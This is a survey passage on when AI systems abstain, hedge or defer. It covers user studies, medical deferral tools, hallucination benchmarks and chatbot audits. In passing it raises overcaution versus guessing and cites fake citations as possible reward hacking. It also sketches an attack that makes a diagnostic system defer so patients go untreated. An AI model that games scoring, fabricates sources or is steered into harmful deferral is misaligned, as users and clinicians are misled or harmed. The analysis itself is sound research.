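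In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, so on a natural reading the threshold for declining to answer should vary with the user's purpose. Someone who asks for a best guess should get one, with its uncertainty made clear, while someone checking a drug dose needs to be told that the model can't answer reliably.

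Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists calibration among the parts of honesty the constitution covers. But Anthropic also writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", that the risks of too much caution are as real as those of harm or dishonesty, and that failing to provide useful information is a direct downside.

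If a scoring rule literally treated losing a right answer as equally bad as giving a wrong one, the penalty for a wrong answer would be 1 and the threshold for answering would be 50% confidence. Anthropic gives no such number, and calling two risks equally real doesn't make them equally bad in every case. A 50% threshold may be suitable for a quiz but would be reckless for a question about a drug dose.

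## Studies of how people respond when a system abstains

Suppose a system answers 70% of cases with 92% accuracy and hands the other 30% to people. If the people get 80% of those right, overall accuracy is 88%. But a system that abstains well hands over the cases it would probably get wrong, and people may find those hard too. If they get only 65% right, overall accuracy falls to 84%.

Whether handing cases to people is worthwhile depends on how the system would have done on the same cases. People who score 65% on them raise overall accuracy by 1.5 points if the system would have scored 60%, and lower it by 1.5 points if the system would have scored 70%.

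Developers often estimate how well people perform from old records of their work. If the records cover the same cases the AI passes on, the estimate accounts for how difficult those cases are. But people may judge a case differently when they know an AI has passed on it.

### What to tell people about a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They recruited 198 paid participants through the research website Prolific and asked them whether each photograph showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which an AI model had deferred, with one of four messages chosen at random for each photograph. The table shows how often participants were right. The last column is calculated from the averages reported in the paper.

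| Message | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction reduced their accuracy. When people weren't told about the deferral, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points if it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points if it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the model's correct predictions, so seeing those predictions had less room to help.

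People also did worse on the photographs that the model got wrong. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of the others. The researchers had deliberately chosen a sample in which the model was wrong half the time, but it was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs. With that mix, the participants would have scored roughly 60%, barely better than the model.

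Trained people might do better. Two experts who worked with the photographs took the same test. Both were more accurate when they knew about the deferral, but two people are too few to show how much experts gain.

### Deferring to clinicians

The best-known results on deferral in medicine come from CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. They designed it to work with an existing diagnostic model that can't be changed. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate, for each of the model's confidence scores, whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right. It defers to the clinicians at the scores where they are more likely to be right.

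CoDoC, which defers some of a diagnostic model's cases to clinicians, was tested on breast X-rays from 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally examine each case and a third may settle disagreements. The readers had detected 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. The diagnostic model alone would have scored 64.9% and 93.9%. Deferring some cases to the readers would have raised the scores to 68.3% and 96.9% and cut the readers' workload by about two thirds. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial products. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped much.

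The researchers in this study used decisions that clinicians had made years earlier, without AI, and assumed that they would decide the same way again if the system deferred a case to them. No clinician actually received a deferred case, so Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine case histories of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease). A patient could have any combination of the three.

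The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, about half of them saw an AI's scores for all three conditions. The rest saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers only the conditions whose scores were withheld from the second group.

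| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (share of patients without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (share of patients with the condition) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The wrong predictions caused overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatments back to normal but did not reduce missed treatments. The clinicians seem to have treated a deferral as weak evidence that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that when the AI defers, it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the displayed scores may have drawn their attention to those conditions and away from the deferred ones. This could also explain the difference from Bondi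 and colleagues' result, since their participants never saw a prediction and a deferral for different parts of the same case.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may explain the smaller rise, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

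The comparison with unaided work is weakened by the order of the cases. Those without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the later errors. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions avoids this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians to the two groups at random. But they tested each group only against the cases without AI, so the 5-point advantage for withholding may partly be chance. The rise in missed treatments is still a warning about CoDoC, whose gain in detected cancers was less than one percentage point. A much smaller rise in missed cases among the deferred X-rays could erase that gain.

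### Whether people trust the remaining answers more

If a system says "I don't know" when it is unsure, its other answers deserve more trust. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people do trust those answers more. They call the "unable to answer" replies refusals, but these are abstentions, because the system said that information was missing or conflicting. The 599 participants, again from Prolific, each read replies to 18 general questions. The system abstained on none, two or four of them, depending on the participant's group.

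Participants rated the remaining answers as equally accurate in every group. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't take abstention as a sign that a system is selective. But in every group, exactly half of the remaining answers were false. The system that abstained four times gave seven true answers and seven false ones. Its abstentions had removed as many true answers as false ones, so participants who gave it no extra credit were right. The experiment can't show whether people would notice a system whose abstentions removed more false answers than true ones.

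The participants could tell true answers from false ones to some extent, but they still preferred a false answer to none. On a five-point satisfaction scale, true answers scored about 0.75 points above false ones, while answers in general scored about 1.9 points above abstentions. If raters in preference training also prefer false answers to abstentions, their ratings will push models to guess.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured people's behavior rather than their ratings of a system. The 455 Prolific participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group was first told that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two randomly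 chosen decisions the system replied "No advice available".

On the last two decisions, people got the same kind of advice whether the system had abstained earlier or had always advised. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% accepted the advice if the system had always advised, and 53.3% accepted it if the system had abstained earlier. Among the other 340, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two differences nearly cancel out across the whole sample, so a company that tested abstention on all its users at once might see no effect.

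The self-rated experts didn't report more confidence in the AI's advice after it had abstained. Their acceptance of the advice mostly held steady, while acceptance declined among experts who always got advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to mental effort, because experts reported about 20% less of it when the system sometimes abstained. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point increase, so most of it remains unexplained.

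The advice given to the comparison group may explain part of this result. When the other group got no advice, the comparison group got a recommendation to switch to a different good option, even if the first choice was just as good. People who thought they knew the subject may have grown tired of these needless corrections. The study found no link between the number of disagreements an expert encountered and later acceptance of advice, but the comparison group included only about half of the 115 experts.

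Accepting more advice was harmless here because the advice was always correct. Abstention seems to have reduced experts' underreliance, their rejection of correct advice. If the system were sometimes wrong, the same increase in acceptance could lead to more overreliance.

### Whether abstention drives people away

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, frequent abstention didn't significantly change people's overall opinion of the system. The measure of opinion combined 13 ratings, including usefulness and intention to use the system again. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the systems that sometimes abstained.

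A short explanation, such as "I found conflicting information", raised satisfaction with an abstention from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system abstained twice. When it abstained four times, the gain was small and could have been chance. Both abstention rates are low compared with that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more than half of the obscure questions in SimpleQA. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and had no use for the answers, so they lost nothing when the system abstained.

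People who use a model for real work may be less tolerant of abstention. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes users' reactions to an AI assistant for policy and development research that tells them when its evidence is insufficient. Some valued its honesty and contrasted it with general chatbots that answer even when unsure. Others saw the abstentions as a limitation, and one said, "I don't want the choice being no answer." Users suggested that the assistant could help them refine the question or direct them to another source.

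Abstention can do harm if people then turn to a worse source. Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Wolczynski and colleagues gave their participants another source to consult. The closest evidence comes from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which participants could use any source they liked to answer medical questions. Without an AI system, 93% of participants searched the internet, and the group's accuracy was 74.2%. With an AI system that always answered, only 19% searched, and accuracy was 63.9%.

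In that experiment, people's alternative was better than the AI, but the researchers had chosen questions so that the AI was right on exactly half. The people without AI also never saw a system abstain. Someone who sees a system abstain might ask a less cautious chatbot instead of searching, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Answers that come with a hedge

Kim and colleagues mainly studied hedging. Their 404 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, and answered eight yes-or-no questions. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. In two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

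| | No hedges | Impersonal | First person | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 points, and an analysis suggests they did so by reducing overreliance on wrong answers. The changes with impersonal hedges were too small to rule out chance. But first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system, so a developer who chose the more popular wording would choose the less effective one.

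The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, participants did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). The hedges may therefore have made people warier of everything the system wrote. That wariness helps when half of the answers are wrong, but with a system that is nearly always right, it would waste time and lead people to reject correct answers.

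A few words at the start of an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this with answers to trivia questions. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Every percentage in the study's list is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences between phrases could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large for that.

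In Kim and colleagues' study, people still gave the same answer as the AI about 73% of the time after a first-person hedge, which seems to conflict with this. But that figure includes people who checked the answer elsewhere and then agreed with it. Even people who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58% of the time.

Wording can help people choose which answers to trust only if it follows the model's actual confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were worse than three language models at judging whether the models' answers were right. The gap narrowed for all three models when the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence, although people's confidence generally remained less accurate than the model's. Models that choose their own wording may not provide this benefit. In Sadi and colleagues'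 tests, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

### Withholding an answer or showing it with a warning

Bondi and colleagues most directly compared abstaining with giving an answer and a warning. People who saw messages such as "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" scored about 58.9%, while those told only that the model had deferred scored 61.9%. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also did somewhat better when they weren't shown the model's wrong predictions, though the predictions they did see carried no warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people given no AI answers were at least as accurate as people given hedged ones, and took about half a minute less per question.

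All three experiments tested answers that were worse than people's own judgement:

| Experiment | AI answers that were right | People's accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues (withheld predictions) | about 11% | 62% |
| Bondi and colleagues (deferred photographs) | 50% | 58% |
| Kim and colleagues (all answers) | 50% | 74% |

The deferral rule calls for withholding such answers, so it is unsurprising that withholding them gave better results. A real selector has to estimate which answers are wrong, and it may withhold much better ones.

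*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a 25% error rate must withhold more than half of its right answers to reach 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are right and 250 are wrong. If the model withholds half of the right answers, it gives the other 375 and can give about 20 wrong ones at a 5% error rate. It withholds 375 right answers and 230 wrong ones, so about 62% of the withheld answers are right.

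Someone who would get only 40% of those questions right on their own would do better to see the answers. With a warning, they could check an answer first or use it for a low-stakes purpose. The same answers are more likely to mislead than help a clinician who would get 80% right. The best choice therefore depends on the reader as well as the model, and a public chatbot usually has little information about how much its reader knows.

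The evidence that warnings work is mixed. First-person hedges reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment but didn't eliminate it. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, showing people a prediction made them less accurate. Adding the word "deferred" recovered some of that accuracy, but people still did worse than with the deferral message alone. Withholding predictions can also do harm, as the rise in missed treatments shows. Hiding doubtful predictions therefore makes much more sense for a hospital that mainly wants to avoid unnecessary treatment than for one that mainly wants to avoid missed treatment.

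User satisfaction is weak evidence for showing more answers, because following the ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would mean showing every answer, including the wrong ones.

### Who took part, and what stayed fixed

Most of the participants were paid online workers, and all the experiments with live participants described in detail above lasted less than about half an hour:

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Source of the AI's output |
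|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | Online workers | 20–30 minutes | Image classifiers from 2021 or earlier |
| Kim and colleagues | Online workers | about 20 minutes | Copilot, July 2023 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | about 20 minutes | Diagnostic model from 2022 |
| Nahar and colleagues | Online workers | about 17 minutes | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Online workers | about 15 minutes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

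The age of the models matters less than it would in a test of the models themselves, because the researchers fixed how often the AI was right. People's habits may have changed more, since someone who has used chatbots every day for three years may read "I'm not sure" differently from someone who was using one for the first time in 2023.

The short sessions are a bigger limitation. In daily use, people find out that some answers were wrong, and they can learn what an abstention means. Wolczynski and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. A twenty-minute session is also too short to test whether someone stops using a system after a month of abstentions.

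None of the five experiments changed the kind of input partway through, so they can't show whether people notice when a selector stops working. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC in several medical settings, but for their second American set of breast X-rays, they retrained the deferral rule on local cases. That result shows that the method can work in a new hospital, but it doesn't show whether an old rule stays reliable when the patients change.

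The experiments didn't include an adversary either, but Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker might harm patients without making a diagnostic system give a false diagnosis. If the attacker could make the system defer on one condition, and clinicians interpreted the deferrals as they did in the experiment, some patients with that condition would go untreated.

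## Audits of deployed systems

In the experiments with people, researchers set how often the AI was right and how often it abstained. In a commercial product, both rates depend on the developer's choices, and outsiders can only estimate them by asking questions and grading the replies.

### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions neither add to it nor subtract from it. By Chow's rule, a model maximizes this score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

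The company behind the benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate in earlier sections divided wrong answers by all questions. This one leaves out the questions that the model got right.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Cohere's Command A+. For two of these models, the published figures imply roughly this breakdown, if partial answers count as abstentions:

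| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or no answer | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Selective risk | 24% | 7% |

Fable knew more of the answers, but when it didn't know one, it gave a wrong answer 69% of the time instead of abstaining. This hallucination rate is different from the share of its answers that were wrong, which was about 24%.

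Gemini is preferable if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

The published scores don't show whether Fable or Gemini is better at recognizing its own errors. Fable answered about 90% of the questions and Gemini about 63%. Fable got 68% of all the questions right, so a perfect selector could have cut its coverage to 63% and removed every error, while a poor one would have left its selective risk near 24%. Telling these cases apart requires Fable's confidence in each answer or its results at several thresholds, and the published scores include neither.

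Oddly, the hallucination rate as defined can also rise when a model replaces abstentions with right answers. If Fable did this for one in every 100 questions, its hallucination rate would rise from 22 ÷ 32, or 69%, to 22 ÷ 31, or 71%.

The rate feeds into the company's widely quoted general index of model ability. According to Raschka, accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10% in the index, and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would add about 0.10 points to Fable's index score for accuracy and subtract about 0.11 for hallucination. Turning a wrong answer into an abstention would add about 0.16. Unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, this index gives credit for abstaining, and it may give too much for a model like Fable.

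A model can also have a low hallucination rate without being useful, since a program that always abstained would score 0%. Before Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026, it listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%.

Still, some leading models have changed a great deal within a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. This was less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both of those were above 80%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's results, at 57%, but its net score of 20 implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 86%, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

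The October revision probably didn't cause the drop in Google's hallucination rate from above 80% to 11%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, and questions that a model gets right don't count towards its hallucination rate. There is also little sign that developers trained on the published questions, since 86 models scored almost the same on these as on the private ones. But the results can't show what Google did, because a stricter threshold and a better confidence score would each lower the rate.

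### Long answers with citations

Abstention is easy to recognize when questions are short and factual. HalluHard, a benchmark with 950 opening questions, tests longer conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A model answers the opening question and two follow-ups, and must cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims per reply by searching the web and opening the cited sources, including PDFs. For programming, it checks the whole reply for packages and functions that don't exist or don't work as described.

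The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail, or of whole replies for programming. A claim can fail because its source doesn't support it, even if it is true. Web search made a large difference to the two models that the benchmark's developers tested with and without it:

| Questions | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
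|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A reader could therefore correctly quote either 60% or 30% as Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on the benchmark. Although search lowered the average rate, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions, and Opus's rose slightly on programming. These models date from late 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

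Search reduced bad references much more than it reduced unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, but the source still failed to support 29.5% of the claims. For GPT-5.2, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while unsupported claims fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many claims remained unsupported partly because the models often couldn't open the PDF of a paper they had found. Readers who check only that a cited paper exists will miss many of these unsupported claims.

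The judge grades only the claims a model makes, so it doesn't count abstention as a failure, even when the model abstains too often. A model that made only its five safest claims in every reply would do well, much as an empty answer passes Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee.

Abstaining early in a conversation may prevent several errors. On questions that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on, and 3–20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later. The developers suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On programming questions, the rate fell instead, perhaps because the follow-up requests were narrower.

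The developers also tested models separately on 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess on the obscure ones. *Starlight Reverie* may therefore be an easier test than a real novel that few people have read. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* proposed a similar comparison to separate missing knowledge from the incentive to guess. The result fits the developers' hypothesis that a model has more reason to guess when it faintly remembers something, but they didn't vary the incentive.

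In the same test, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models abstained less. AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning reduces abstention therefore doesn't hold for every model.

### When chatbots stopped declining

Benchmarks usually test models in controlled settings, while the following audits tested chatbots more or less as the public uses them. *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined how chatbots handle false claims in the news. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested them on questions about British public life. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), published by Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections, covered questions from voters.

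| Audit | Prompts | Period | Systems | How it treats a declined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 false claims, each raised in three ways | August 2025, compared with a year earlier | 10 chatbots | As a failure, but separate from false claims |
| Full Fact | 22 questions, repeated daily | Ten weeks | Several leading chatbots | No separate score |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Popular searches suggested by Google | Up to October 2026 | 7 chatbots and search tools | Together with errors and missing replies |

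NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. Its broader failure rate, which includes declining to respond, went the other way, from 49% to 35%. The difference between the two rates gives the share of prompts that the chatbots declined:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
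| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 35% |

Whether the chatbots improved depends on how harmful it is to repeat a falsehood. Per 100 prompts, they corrected 14 more claims and repeated 17 more. They became slightly worse if repeating a falsehood does as much harm as correcting one does good, and clearly worse if it does more. NewsGuard's broader rate shows an improvement because it counts declining to answer as equivalent to spreading the claim.

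Two changes to the chatbots could explain the result. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had updated them to decline less often and had given them access to the web. The first change would make them answer more prompts, and web access could supply both corrections and the false claims. Because both changes had been made by the second audit, the audit can't show how much each contributed. An experiment that switched web access on and off in the same chatbot could measure its effect separately.

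The small sample of claims adds more uncertainty. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes testing each chatbot with 30 prompts about only ten claims. If one audit happened to draw harder claims, the rates would change even if the chatbots had not.

The prompts also mix abstention with refusal. One version of each prompt comes from an "innocent user" who wants to know about the claim, another assumes the claim is true, and the third tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation. A chatbot that declines the third may be refusing to help with something harmful, but NewsGuard records this as a non-response, just like "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". A drop in non-responses could therefore mean that chatbots abstain less, refuse less, or both. NewsGuard sensibly follows the convention of counting a false claim with a caveat as misinformation.

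A later edition, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. This rate was lower than in August 2025, but the January test included one more chatbot. NewsGuard usually publishes only the average. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that every major chatbot has the problem and that naming the worst would distract from it. The average helps track the industry, but it doesn't help anyone choose a chatbot.

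### Asking the same question every day

Full Fact's staff asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, so their audit could detect changes over time that a single round of questions would miss. They graded replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

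The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current, and in a few cases contradicted themselves from one day to the next.

Several chatbots also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The questions they were answering resemble the underspecified ones in AbstentionBench, where the right response may be to ask for the missing detail. A chatbot could also have given the rule for each nation, so abstaining wasn't the only good option.

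Full Fact gives credit for communicating uncertainty and for recognizing that information may be out of date, so an honest "I don't know" could score well on transparency. However, its five criteria don't separate a chatbot that abstains at the right times from one that answers everything with suitable caveats. The ODI, a British research institute, measured both how often models abstain and how factual they are. It tested 11 models on more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs generated from the British government's website. A set that large can expose rare failures that 22 questions would miss, but the questions were synthetic, and the ODI tested models rather than finished chatbots.

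### Questions from voters

Chatbots have become more willing to discuss elections. Before the British general election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* analyzed 300 replies to 100 questions. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. Outsiders couldn't tell from the replies alone whether Gemini declined because of uncertainty about the facts or because of a company rule to avoid elections. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more willing to answer questions about the US midterms, according to Nix (2026) in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. A study covered in that article found that nearly a third of their answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

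Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, was running a larger audit by then. It collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated something outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The 13.9% is much lower than the "nearly a third" in Nix's article, but that figure included incomplete answers, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots improved in between.

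One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked some of the questions in both English and Spanish. In Spanish, 32% of replies to voting questions were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. These figures combine deliberate abstentions with technical failures, so they can't show that the systems were more cautious in Spanish. Either way, the voter gets no answer, and someone asking in Spanish may have fewer other places to look.

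Non-answers can also make an error rate look better than it is. If the 13.9% was a share of all replies, and 14% of those replies contained no answer, about 16% of the actual answers were wrong. If 32% contained no answer, as in Spanish, that figure would be about 20%. An audit should therefore state whether its error rate includes non-answers in the denominator.

The nonprofit took its prompts word for word from Google's most popular search suggestions, which makes them more realistic than questions written by researchers. But it asked them about every candidate in every race, while real voters ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 14% of questions about voting rules and 3% of questions about candidates. Its overall error rate is about 5% if a fifth of the questions concern voting rules and 8.5% if half do. Auditors don't have the company logs needed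 to work out the true mix, which probably changes as election day approaches and more people need to know where to vote.
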